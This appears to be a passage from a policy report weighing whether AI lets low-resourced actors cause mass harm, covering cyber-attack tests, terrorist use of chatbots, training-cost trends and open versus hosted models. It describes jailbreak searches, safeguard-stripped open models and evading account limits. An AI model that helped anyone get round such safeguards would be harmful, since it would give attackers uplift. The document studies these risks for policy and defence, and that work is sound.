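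For those newer models, the main public evidence is what developers conclude from their own tests. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one (CB-1) for help with known kinds of weapon and a higher one (CB-2) for help with novel kinds. In the system card reporting its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

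This may be consistent with the laboratory trial, because Opus 5.5 came out more than a year after the trial ended, and models had improved a lot in the meantime. Also, unlike an experiment, a threshold is meant to help a company decide when to apply stronger safeguards, and a cautious company will want to apply them before anyone has proved that novices can make a weapon. The CB-1 finding is therefore good evidence that Anthropic takes the risk seriously, and weaker evidence about how many more people could now succeed, which only another trial with real beginners could show.

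### Attacks that happen entirely on computers

In cybersecurity, Walsh told Cybernews, AI agents are already "doing the thing". The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has studied how much of an attack agents can carry out alone. One of its tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. In April 2026 a model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May the figure was 6 of 10.

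Ten attempts are too few to establish a trend, and two equally good models could easily produce results this far apart. But completing the attack even three times is a considerable feat, because failing any one step can end the attempt. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time to finish 30% of its attempts, and about 98.4% of the time to finish 60%. A small gain in reliability can therefore produce a large increase in completed attacks, and a model that nearly always fails may be closer to success than it looks.

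An attacker can also try more than once. With a 30% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 83%. This calculation may not hold against a real target, because the institute's simulation had no active defenders and a failed attempt had no consequences. In a well-protected organisation, security staff and monitoring software look for intruders. Once they find one, they can lock accounts, disconnect machines and fix the weakness that let the intruder in, which makes the next attempt harder. An attack that is easy to detect might do well in the simulation but fail within minutes against a bank.

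Unlike a bank, a small company or a local clinic may have nobody watching its network, so the simulation is perhaps closer to reality there. Taking over one such network can ruin the organisation and endanger people who depend on it, but it can't easily cause a catastrophe on the scale of cutting off a country's electricity. The test also doesn't show that a beginner could get the same results. The testers were specialists, and a member of the public would have to get the model to cooperate, choose a target and avoid being traced. Breaking in used to demand years of training, but it may no longer be the hardest part of an attack.

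Criminals have begun to use models in this way. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude for large-scale extortion and to produce ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. The ransomware packages sold for up to $1,200, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr, which cited the Guardian. A lone individual with a few thousand dollars could afford that. However, criminals were selling ransomware to each other long before chatbots, so we can't learn much from the price about what AI changed. It matters more whether the seller could have written the software without a model. If not, this is a clear case of substitution, and the model created a supplier who would not otherwise have existed.

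Ardi Janjeva, a researcher at Britain's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, found the examples worrying but said at the time that there was not yet a "critical mass" of real incidents. Some of the best-known incidents also provide little evidence about people with few resources. Anthropic's August disclosure included North Koreans who used Claude to apply for jobs at foreign technology companies under false pretences, and they were not isolated amateurs. A Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, had Claude carry out much of the work in a hacking campaign. A state can supply the expert supervision, infrastructure and choice of targets that a lone individual lacks, so the campaign is evidence of what a model can do when skilled people use it.

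### What violent attackers have used AI for

The most widely quoted count of violent cases comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist use of the internet and tests how readily models help would-be attackers. Its July press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), counted over 30 publicly known cases in which terrorists, extremists or other mass attackers had used AI as an "operational assistant". The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. They include foiled plots as well as attacks, according to an article by the organisation's director, Adam Hadley, quoted in WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026). The technology site ENTER.CO repeated the press release's figures in October.

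A death would count as "linked to" AI whether the killer learned to build a bomb from a chatbot or only asked it a few questions and then used a knife. Nobody has estimated how many of the 70 deaths would not have happened without AI. The number could be close to zero or a large part of the total.

The cases are also a small part of all political and extremist violence. In the United States, the extremism research organisation ISD counted 39 attacks, which killed 50 people, and 35 disrupted plots in 2025. That is about twice as many incidents as the AI cases Tech Against Terrorism has recorded worldwide. The two organisations use different definitions, and the AI count is surely incomplete. Investigators don't always search a suspect's chat history, and a model running on the attacker's own computer may leave no record with any company.

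#### Individuals and small cells

The attacks by individuals mostly involved ordinary weapons. In May 2025 a 16-year-old in Finland stabbed three classmates after spending months with a chatbot refining a manifesto and a plan, according to the security association ASIS International. He did not need AI to use a knife. If it made a difference, which is possible, it was probably by helping him stay organised and keep going rather than by making him more capable. Chat logs confirm that the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives and about evading the police, but he might have found the same answers with a search engine.

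In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in a shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. The family of a wounded child is suing OpenAI over the "information, guidance, and assistance" that they say ChatGPT gave the attacker. OpenAI had suspended the attacker's account in June 2025 after repeated questions about gun violence, but it didn't tell the police. Brian Fishman, who heads strategic risks policy at the company, told a British public inquiry that staff had seen no credible and imminent plan at the time, according to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*.

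As that account suggests, a person who plans an attack with a hosted chatbot is describing the plan to a company, and discussions of uplift tend to leave out the risk this creates for the attacker. The same inquiry heard that OpenAI had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement about credible and imminent attack planning. Some of those people may never have intended to act, but if even a few were serious, using a chatbot made their attacks less likely to succeed. For hosted models, the net uplift is what the advice adds minus the extra risk of being caught. This protection has gaps, since the company noticed something at Tumbler Ridge and the attack still went ahead.

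The deadliest case with a clear technical element is the car bombing near the Red Fort in Delhi, which killed at least a dozen people in November 2025. The cell behind it was aligned with al-Qaeda and had its own engineer, who researched explosives with both ChatGPT and YouTube, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). AI may have saved him time or prevented mistakes. But he already had technical skill and was also using YouTube, so it would be hard to argue that the cell needed ChatGPT to build the bomb.

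#### Boko Haram

Much more detailed evidence comes from Nigeria, where the terrorism researcher Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram in summer 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). They said that foreign members of Islamic State introduced the group to AI from about 2023, bringing laptops and paid subscriptions (Premium Times, *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*).

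Former Boko Haram members described specific benefits from AI. When the army dug trenches around its bases to stop motorcycle attacks, fighters asked a chatbot how to modify their motorcycles to jump across. One former member said that commanders used to send 200 fighters on a raid and lose 60, but learned with AI's help that sending 20 sometimes made more sense (Modern Ghana, *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*). Another said that AI had made the group's bombs more powerful. "Trial-and-error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," he told Juelich (Aleke, 2026, *Boko Haram Uses AI to Make Bombs, Plot Operations*).

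His remark helps to explain who gains from advice. An experienced bomb-maker can understand an answer, judge whether it is plausible and use it the same day, and it can spare him experiments that might have killed him. The novices in the Boston trial had none of this background, and the models' mistakes held them up. If that pattern is general, AI advice mainly helps people who are already capable. That makes a group with some skill, such as Aum, more dangerous, but this is a different danger from the untrained loner Amodei describes.

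Boko Haram is not a low-resourced actor. Its insurgency has killed more than 35,000 people in 17 years. According to Dnews' *«Απλώς ρώτα το Grok»*, one faction had a 23-person AI unit that answered fighters' questions, and both factions staffed such units with engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers. A lone individual can use the same chatbot but has no such specialists to build what it suggests.

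The accounts may also be inaccurate. Juelich had no records from the AI companies, and she says that her study, which documents what former members believe, can't determine whether AI measurably improved the group's performance. They may have credited a new and impressive tool with successes that came from experience or from their foreign trainers. Her interviewees were also last involved with the group in 2024, according to ADF Magazine, so they were describing models that are now several generations old. Current models might help more, though the safeguards have changed too.

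In a statement in HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich argues that people have badly underestimated how far terrorists have adopted AI and should treat it as "a present and growing national security threat". Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told Modern Ghana that AI is a "force multiplier" and is less likely to produce new kinds of attack or new weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

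These views are compatible. A group that already kills thousands of people can kill more with better planning, and that is reason enough for governments to act. But premise 2 is about people who could not cause mass harm before. In the cases recorded so far, attackers have used guns, knives, car bombs and motorcycles, all of which earlier attackers used without AI.

The premise that AI gives dangerous capabilities to people with few resources is strongest for computer attacks, where a model can replace the skill itself and the remaining doubts are mostly about defenders and scale. For biological weapons, it is still largely a forecast. That forecast may well be right, since the only large trial is already out of date and at least one developer believes its models have reached a dangerous level of capability. Anyone who wants to restrict training because of this forecast has to argue that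 waiting for proof would be too dangerous, because the proof might come from an epidemic.

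## Whether an individual could train a dangerous model

Premise 3 is that low-resourced actors can't train a dangerous model themselves. They plainly can't train the leading models of 2026, and they probably won't be able to train the leading models of any later year, because the companies that make those models will keep outspending everyone else. But an attacker only needs a model good enough for the attack, and the cost of training a model to any fixed standard keeps falling. Premise 3 will therefore eventually stop being true, but it is hard to estimate when.

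### What a leading model takes now

The largest publicly known training run produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that it used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and might sustain 40% of that rate during training. On those assumptions, training Grok 4 would have taken 40,000 H100s a year. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

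Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so newer models may well have used more compute, but developers of closed models disclose too little for outsiders to tell. When a developer gives too few details for a direct estimate, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training compute roughly from its benchmark scores. It is safest to treat 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> as a minimum for today's frontier.

The most expensive training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart based on Epoch AI's data. That figure covers only the hardware and energy for the run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs for models it released. Much of the rest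 paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Final runs also took a minority of the spending at two much smaller Chinese developers, about 23% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million.

Data and staff add to the cost of training. Training datasets have grown from billions to trillions of data points, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the biggest developers now spend billions of dollars on data. These developers also need engineers who can keep tens of thousands of chips working on one calculation, which gets harder as the cluster grows.

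A small group can get a few good chips, but it can't afford forty thousand of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Cloud companies rent out much of the remainder by the hour.

### Why the cost of a fixed capability falls

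Pilz and colleagues describe the falling cost with two functions. A developer spends *i* dollars on compute. The first function, *f<sub>h</sub>*, converts the money into a number of operations, and depends on the hardware. The second, *f<sub>a</sub>*, converts the operations into performance, and depends on the algorithms. Performance is then:

*p* = *f<sub>a</sub>*(*f<sub>h</sub>*(*i*))

Here *p* is performance, not the probability of an attack. Performance is something directly measurable, such as how accurately a model predicts text. A capability is what that performance lets the model do, such as solve coding problems. Performance tends to rise smoothly with compute, but a capability may appear abruptly, so it is hard to predict how much performance a dangerous capability needs.

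Both functions improve over time. The number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning GPUs doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Researchers also keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations. Together these changes cut the cost of training one standard image classifier from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

An improvement in efficiency always has two effects. A fixed budget buys more performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the *performance effect*, and a given capability costs less, which they call the *access effect*. For example, if $10 million buys exactly enough performance for some capability this year and efficiency improves by next year, $10 million will then buy more than enough, and some smaller sum will be just enough.

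To show how this affects different actors, Pilz and colleagues imagine a "Capability X" that any model has once its performance passes a certain level. At first, nobody can afford to train such a model. After one round of improvements, the large compute investor can, while the secondary actor and the individual have better models than before but still fall short. After a second round, the secondary actor can too. After the third, even the individual can, but by then the large investor's models are far beyond that level.

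If everyone has the same chips and algorithms, the actor with the largest budget gets the highest performance and reaches each new level first. In practice, leaders have further advantages because they have raised their spending much faster than anyone else and increasingly keep their methods secret. In 2019 OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2, but in 2023 it published almost none of this for GPT-4.

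In most cases, the first model with a new dangerous capability will probably belong to one of a few companies, which then have some time before others can build the same thing. There are exceptions, such as specialised biological models that need little compute. A leading developer can also build a capability first but miss it in testing, so that a user finds it after release.

The access effect can be harmful even if the leaders keep their advantage. In a business such as algorithmic trading, an old model may be worthless once competitors have a better one, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be just as much help after the leaders had developed better ones, unless they had used their lead to build a defence.

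### Eight chips for a year

A small group that rents eight H100s for a year could perform about 10<sup>23</sup> operations, if each chip runs at 40% of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Denain and Wu assume rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for a closely related chip, and at those prices the year would cost $105,000 to $210,000. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or 200 times as many as the group could perform in that year.

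If the compute needed for GPT-4's performance falls threefold every year, the gap shrinks from a factor of 200 to 67, then 22, then 7, and closes in the fifth year. The wait in years is log(gap) ÷ log(yearly improvement). The table gives this wait for four published rates of improvement. It also includes an individual who spends $5,000 renting the same chips at $2 an hour, which buys about 3.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

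| Builder and target | Gap | 3× a year | 6× | 16× | 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight chips, GPT-4 | 200 | 4.8 years | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Eight chips, a 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> model | 5,000 | 7.8 years | 4.8 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| $5,000, GPT-4 | 5,600 | 7.8 years | 4.8 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| $5,000, a 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> model | 140,000 | 10.8 years | 6.6 | 4.3 | 2.9 |

Because the improvements compound, even a large gap in budget can add only a short wait. The individual has about a twenty-eighth of the group's budget but waits only 0.8 to 3 years longer. If a dangerous model appeared in late 2026 after a training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the group could match it between late 2028 and mid-2034, depending on which rate is right.

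### Why the published rates differ

The slowest rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI. It starts from a known relationship between a model's prediction error *L*, its number of weights *N* and the amount of training text *D*:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

*E* is the error that remains however large the model gets, and the other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. The researchers treated each year of progress as if it had made *N* and *D* larger, and estimated by how much. Using 231 models from 2012 to 2023, they found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). At that rate, the compute needed falls 2.7-fold a year, which people usually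 round to 3. The estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the later training where much of the recent progress has been.

The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combines 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. It estimates how much of the gain in capability comes from extra compute alone and attributes the rest to better methods. Only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data for this estimate. Two imply improvements of 4- and 5-fold a year, and the third implies 20-fold. With the uncertainty in each included, the range is 1- to 50-fold.

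The two fastest rates are from one analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For each of several scores on a combined benchmark index, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through their compute over time. The median line falls 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the lines he trusted more is almost 60-fold. After considering other studies, his best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

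Scher's lines range from a 2-fold to a 30,000-fold yearly improvement. One reader objected that a method with such erratic results can't be reliable. The reader also argued that models like Grok 3, whose developer had probably used extra compute to make up for poor algorithms, made later models look too efficient. Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama model. The median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold. This answers the objection about those two models, but the method still selects whichever model seems to have used the least compute, so any underestimate of a model's compute makes progress look faster.

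The studies also disagree about whether to count models that learned from the outputs of stronger ones (*distillation*). Ho and colleagues exclude them to isolate progress in methods, while Scher includes them to measure how quickly others catch up. Scher's choice fits an attacker's situation better, provided a stronger model already exists to learn from. An individual trying to build something nobody had built before would be limited to the slower rate of progress without distillation.

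Another difficulty is that progress may depend on the size of the training run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older one. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If the advantage keeps growing with scale, much of the progress measured at the frontier comes from companies running a few good ideas at ever larger scale, and someone with eight chips would miss part of it. The researchers estimate that someone training at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which is what the eight chips can do, gains only about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, closing the gap with GPT-4 would take 6.6 years. But the experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, so the estimate extends a trend across five powers of ten.

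Evidence from small models that people have trained points the other way. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The least compute a major developer needed to train a model that scored 15% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold in about two years, to roughly 2.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. That much compute costs $2,600 to $5,200 at the rental prices above. An individual can afford it, though a model had already reached that score in January 2023. When small developers are included, the compute needed fell nearly 8,000-fold.

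Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found much slower progress. They used older models to estimate the highest score developers could normally expect from a given amount of pre-training compute, then checked whether newer models beat it. The old limits held up well on four of six benchmarks, but kept rising in mathematics. This is hard to reconcile with 16-fold progress every year. The results may differ partly because Scher follows a few record-setting models, while Zhang and colleagues look at what good developers typically achieve. If so, an ordinary developer, and certainly an amateur, would do worse than the fastest rates suggest.

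An Epoch AI newsletter, which isn't presented as the institute's official view, gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Tenfold seems a reasonable central figure for a builder who can learn from stronger models. At that rate, the 200-fold gap would close in 2.3 years and the 5,000-fold gap in 3.7. Across the 80% interval, closing the larger gap would take from 2 to 12 years, so a policy should put little weight on any single date.

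### A check against GPT-4

GPT-4 appeared in March 2023. Eight chips could match it around the start of 2028 at a threefold rate, in early 2026 at a sixfold rate and in early 2025 at a sixteenfold rate, so the dates for some of these predictions have already passed.

GPT-4 scores 21.5 on the index that Scher used. His trend line for the compute needed to score at least 20 falls 8.6-fold a year between March 2023 and July 2025, or about 150-fold in total. That would bring the compute needed down to about 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, only slightly more than the eight chips can do in a year. The line passes 10<sup>23</sup> around the end of summer 2025. These figures are calculated from the trend, not measured from a particular model. The trend doesn't depend heavily on any one of the eight models that define it. Leaving them out one at a time gives rates between about 8-fold and 33-fold a year.

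DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which a Chinese company released in September 2025, scored 65.9 on the same index. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than a fifth of GPT-4's.

So the three-fold rate seems to understate how quickly smaller models caught up with GPT-4, at least on benchmarks. But benchmarks probably overstate the newer models' abilities. Developers train for popular tests, some test questions leak into the training data, and the index includes tasks for AI agents that few developers were training for in early 2023. Newer models can also use more compute on each answer, which the training figures don't include. A small model that matches GPT-4's score may still be worse at work that no benchmark covers, such as helping with a weapon.

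Nothing in the evidence on uplift suggests that a model as capable as GPT-4 would let a novice cause mass harm either, so a small group's ability to train one now would not in itself make premise 3 false. Models from 2026 or later are more worrying, and the wait before a small group could train their equivalents has only just begun.

### What the example leaves out

The table assumes that the group uses all its compute on one successful training run. In reality, its first attempt might fail, and it would need smaller experiments to find settings that work. If it followed OpenAI's pattern and used only a tenth of its compute on the final run, the gap would be ten times larger. That would add 2.1 years to the wait at the threefold rate and 0.6 years at the sixtyfold rate. Followers should need fewer experiments than leaders, since they can copy what worked. Denain and Wu find that MiniMax's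 spending fits this expectation but Z.ai's doesn't, and two companies are too few to settle the question.

Know-how could matter more. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft gets about 60 times as much out of each unit of compute as small developers do. A group one-sixtieth as efficient as the best developer would wait another 3.7 years at the threefold rate, or 1 year at the sixtyfold rate. Even at an experienced developer, one model can be more than 40 times as efficient as another. Some of what the best companies know eventually spreads through publications and departing staff, but their secrets account for about half of the efficiency gains in small models from major developers.

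Data is a related obstacle. Epoch AI argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress is better training data, such as filtered text, synthetic examples and practice tasks made by paid specialists. A small group can download some of this data and have a stronger model generate more, but it can't commission a billion dollars' worth of practice tasks. For biology, the group might need material that isn't public, or experts to judge whether the model's answers are right, and it is already short of experts.

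Cheaper hardware helps the group. If operations per dollar keep doubling every two years, a budget that rents eight H100s today will rent the equivalent of sixteen in two years. If algorithms improve threefold a year, this cuts the wait to match GPT-4 from 4.8 years to 3.7. It makes little difference if they improve sixteenfold a year, because most of the gain then comes from the algorithms.

The year of training also adds to the wait, since the group can't use methods that appear after it has started. The group could cut the training to a month by renting 96 chips at about the same cost, though running more chips together takes more skill.

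The largest uncertainty is what happens when AI systems do the research. An agent that writes training code and diagnoses failed runs could do the work of some of the engineers a small group lacks. If the agent were a hosted model, the provider could see the work, but training a language model looks like ordinary business and would arouse much less suspicion than questions about explosives.

Automated research at the leading companies might speed up algorithmic progress for everyone who learned the results. *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives about a 15% chance that, once AI research is automated, efficiency would improve 100,000-fold in a year, more than enough to close the 5,000-fold gap. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that if better algorithms help mainly in large training runs, progress with a fixed amount of compute eventually stalls. The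 paper leaves open the possibility that researchers short of compute would instead find algorithms that make better use of small runs, which is the kind of progress that would help an individual most. The companies would probably have such methods first, and how soon an individual could use them would depend on how well the companies kept them secret.

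## Whether an individual could use a dangerous model that others trained

A small group might need two to twelve years to train its own version of a dangerous model, but it could open an account to use someone else's in minutes. Premise 4 claims that low-resourced actors can use a dangerous model once others have trained it, and that nobody can undo its spread. The claim about spread is true for published weights but false for hosted models, which the owner can switch off. It is harder to judge whether low-resourced actors can use such a model, because that depends on how well safeguards work, how good the freely available models are and what it takes to run them.

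### Getting a hosted model to help

A hosted model costs its user very little, because many chatbots have a free version and the provider supplies the hardware. The former Boko Haram members Juelich interviewed had used major frontier systems, and she mentions that the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, used Anthropic's Claude Code to write guidance software for a rocket.

The main obstacle is the developer's safeguards. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, described the full set in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests even when the user disguises them. Doing this well usually takes over a million GPU hours of finding weaknesses and training against them, or roughly $2 million at the rental prices in the previous section. Separate monitors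 can check each request, each answer and the course of a long conversation. The developer can also watch accounts and quietly restrict a user who keeps asking about biohazards.

Watching accounts matters because limiting the number of attempts can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. The *International AI Safety Report* gives skilled attackers a 50% chance of success in ten attempts, or about 7% per attempt if the attempts are independent. A provider that closed the account after three failed attempts would cut the attacker's chance from 50% to about 19%. But an attacker who could keep opening new accounts would soon reach ten attempts anyway, so closing accounts works only if the provider can identify its users.

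The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigators had little trouble of this kind. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended, IBTimes UK reported. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, and the investigators couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or a fault. OpenAI later took the requests that had produced 325 of the responses and tried them on GPT-6 Astra, a newer model. It said the newer model generally refused more of them, but the GAO did not verify this.

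Safeguards also differ a lot between companies. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, searched for *universal jailbreaks*, single methods that get a model to answer harmful requests across a whole subject. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the cost of finding one for each model and each kind of danger. Some defences held up well, while others failed quickly and cheaply. Where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, it gives a statistical lower bound on the cost, because a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. For example, if 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 1%, so an attacker should expect to need more than 100 attempts.

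FAR.AI warns that terrorists who fail to get help from one model could try others. If so, the best company's safeguards matter less than the weakest safeguards on any model that is good enough for the attack.

Some of a company's models can also be easier to jailbreak than others. In October 2025 NBC News tried a simple jailbreak on several OpenAI models, according to Mediafax's *Sistemele de siguranță ale ChatGPT pot fi păcălite*. GPT-5 resisted in all 20 tests, but the jailbreak worked on two smaller models, also available in ChatGPT, in almost half of their tests. Even GPT-5's perfect score doesn't show that it resists reliably, since a model that fails 10% of the time would still have a 12% chance of passing all 20 tests.

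Casper says no known attack works on a model with every layer in place and at its best. The GAO's success doesn't necessarily contradict him. Few companies may have all the layers, and those that do probably concentrate them on biological weapons, as Anthropic does with the expensive classifiers that Amodei describes. The GAO asked about a bombing and an attack on the electricity grid. Hosted models may be best defended where the potential death toll is highest, and a person planning a more ordinary attack may find them much easier to use.

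The developer can also restrict or withdraw a hosted model after release, as Hadley (2026) notes in *Guardrails Under Test*. In 2026 the US government demanded that Anthropic stop providing Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. According to GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, Anthropic took the model offline within days of its release and implied that the government had acted because of a single jailbreak. Withdrawing a model prevents further use, including by AI agents that need it for every step, but users keep the answers it has already given them.

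### Tech Against Terrorism's test of 134 models

Tech Against Terrorism ran the widest comparison of hosted and open models, giving 134 of them more than 200 requests that someone planning an attack might make. According to ENTER.CO, the researchers went through the requests three times. They openly said they were terrorists in one round, presented the requests as part of a clandestine operation in another, and signed them as a security researcher in the third.

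CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* defines a failing model as one that gave at least one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or that scored below 90 out of 100 for refusing consistently, with more weight on the most serious subjects. By that standard, 81 models failed, only two passed completely, and 51 fell in between.

A model that refuses 99% of requests about mass-casualty subjects would probably fail this standard if the test included 100 of them, because the chance that it answers at least one is 63%. Such a strict test makes sense if an attacker lacks only one answer, but most attacks need many correct answers that fit together. Tech Against Terrorism also says that its benchmark doesn't measure whether a person could act on the model's answers. A failure therefore shows that a model's safeguards have a gap, but not that the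 model gives its user much uplift.

The models were almost nine times as likely to answer when the user claimed, without proof, to be a researcher, although they still answered only 16.9% of those requests. The claim presumably works because some people who make it are telling the truth. A provider that refused them all would lose legitimate customers, but it could ask for proof before giving the most sensitive help. That would slightly inconvenience real virologists and stop most impostors.

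Hadley reports in *Guardrails Under Test* that an earlier pilot of the benchmark found "meaningful uplift" in almost a third of responses. The lower October figure may not reflect progress, since the two runs may have used different models and requests. "Uplift" here is also a judgement about the answers, as nobody compared people who had a model with people who didn't.

Accounts of the October results differ on whether closed models were safer than open ones. CBS News reports that the two scored similarly. ENTER.CO, relying on WIRED's account, reports that the big companies' closed models did better on average. Both could be right if closed models from smaller companies did badly.

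Open and closed models with equal scores would not be equally safe, because the scores apply to each model as its developer released it, and other people can alter an open model and share the result. Tech Against Terrorism also tested copies with the trained refusals removed, and every one failed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, scored 97 in its original form and about 3 in an altered one.

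In 2024, a version without safeguards appeared online an average of more than 24 days after a new open model's release. The average is now under three days, and for one model from the Chinese company Alibaba it took 24 hours. A developer that discovers a problem a week after release will therefore usually be too late to prevent such a version from appearing.

An attacker doesn't need the skill to modify a model, because others have already published modified ones for free. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, and found a growing number of models modified to get around safeguards. By autumn 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had counted more than 29,000 repositories there that advertised models as uncensored or unprotected. Casper puts the number of uncensored models at 15,000. These counts depend heavily on how the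 search is done and probably include many near-duplicates, but even a few hundred models would be plenty for an attacker.

CBS News adds that Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence of terrorists or extremist groups using the models, apart from one extremist chatbot. A neo-Nazi had used an altered model to train it, and charged $14.88 for access. The finding presumably covers only altered models, because the same organisation has recorded over 30 cases in which attackers used AI of some kind. So far there is a large supply of unprotected models and little sign that violent people want them. They may not know about these models, or the popular chatbots may be good enough for their purposes. They may also be using them without leaving a trace, since no company monitors a model that someone runs at home.

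### How far open models lag behind

An unprotected model is dangerous only if it is also capable, and the most capable models are still hosted. Several groups have estimated how long open models take to catch up.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight and closed models on computer attacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI has measured this lag both with an index that combines many kinds of test and, in *Open-weight models*, with an index of cyber tests only.

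| Measured by | Abilities | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Computer attacks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Computer attacks | 6 to 7 months |

A four-month lag still makes a noticeable difference in quality. On Epoch AI's general index, the average gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

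The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The trends were similar, but the gap was almost twice as large on the private benchmarks, possibly because developers train for the public ones. The post adds that private benchmarks might exaggerate the gap, because the people who run them often use open models through outside hosting companies, some of which may run the models badly.

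Doubling Epoch AI's general figure gives eight months, still far less than the two years or more a small group would need to train an equivalent model, so the date that matters for most low-resourced actors is when a company publishes a dangerous model.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the results. Part of the evaluation measured how far a model got towards exploiting each of 41 weaknesses in the component of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Kimi K3's safeguards blocked none of this work. The model did better than GLM-5.2 and set a record for open models, but it couldn't manage the hardest levels and remained well behind the leading US models.

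Open models can score far below closed models while trailing them by only several months, because closed models have been improving so quickly at these tasks. For an attacker, the lag matters more than the gap in scores. A model that can break into a poorly defended hospital can still do so after a better one exists, unless defenders have used the better one to fix the hospital's software.

Casper, who puts the general lag at about six months, thinks an open model might match the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. All such forecasts depend on companies near the frontier continuing to publish their weights, which they have no obligation to do. If the few leading open developers stopped, the lag would start to grow.

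### What it takes to run an open model

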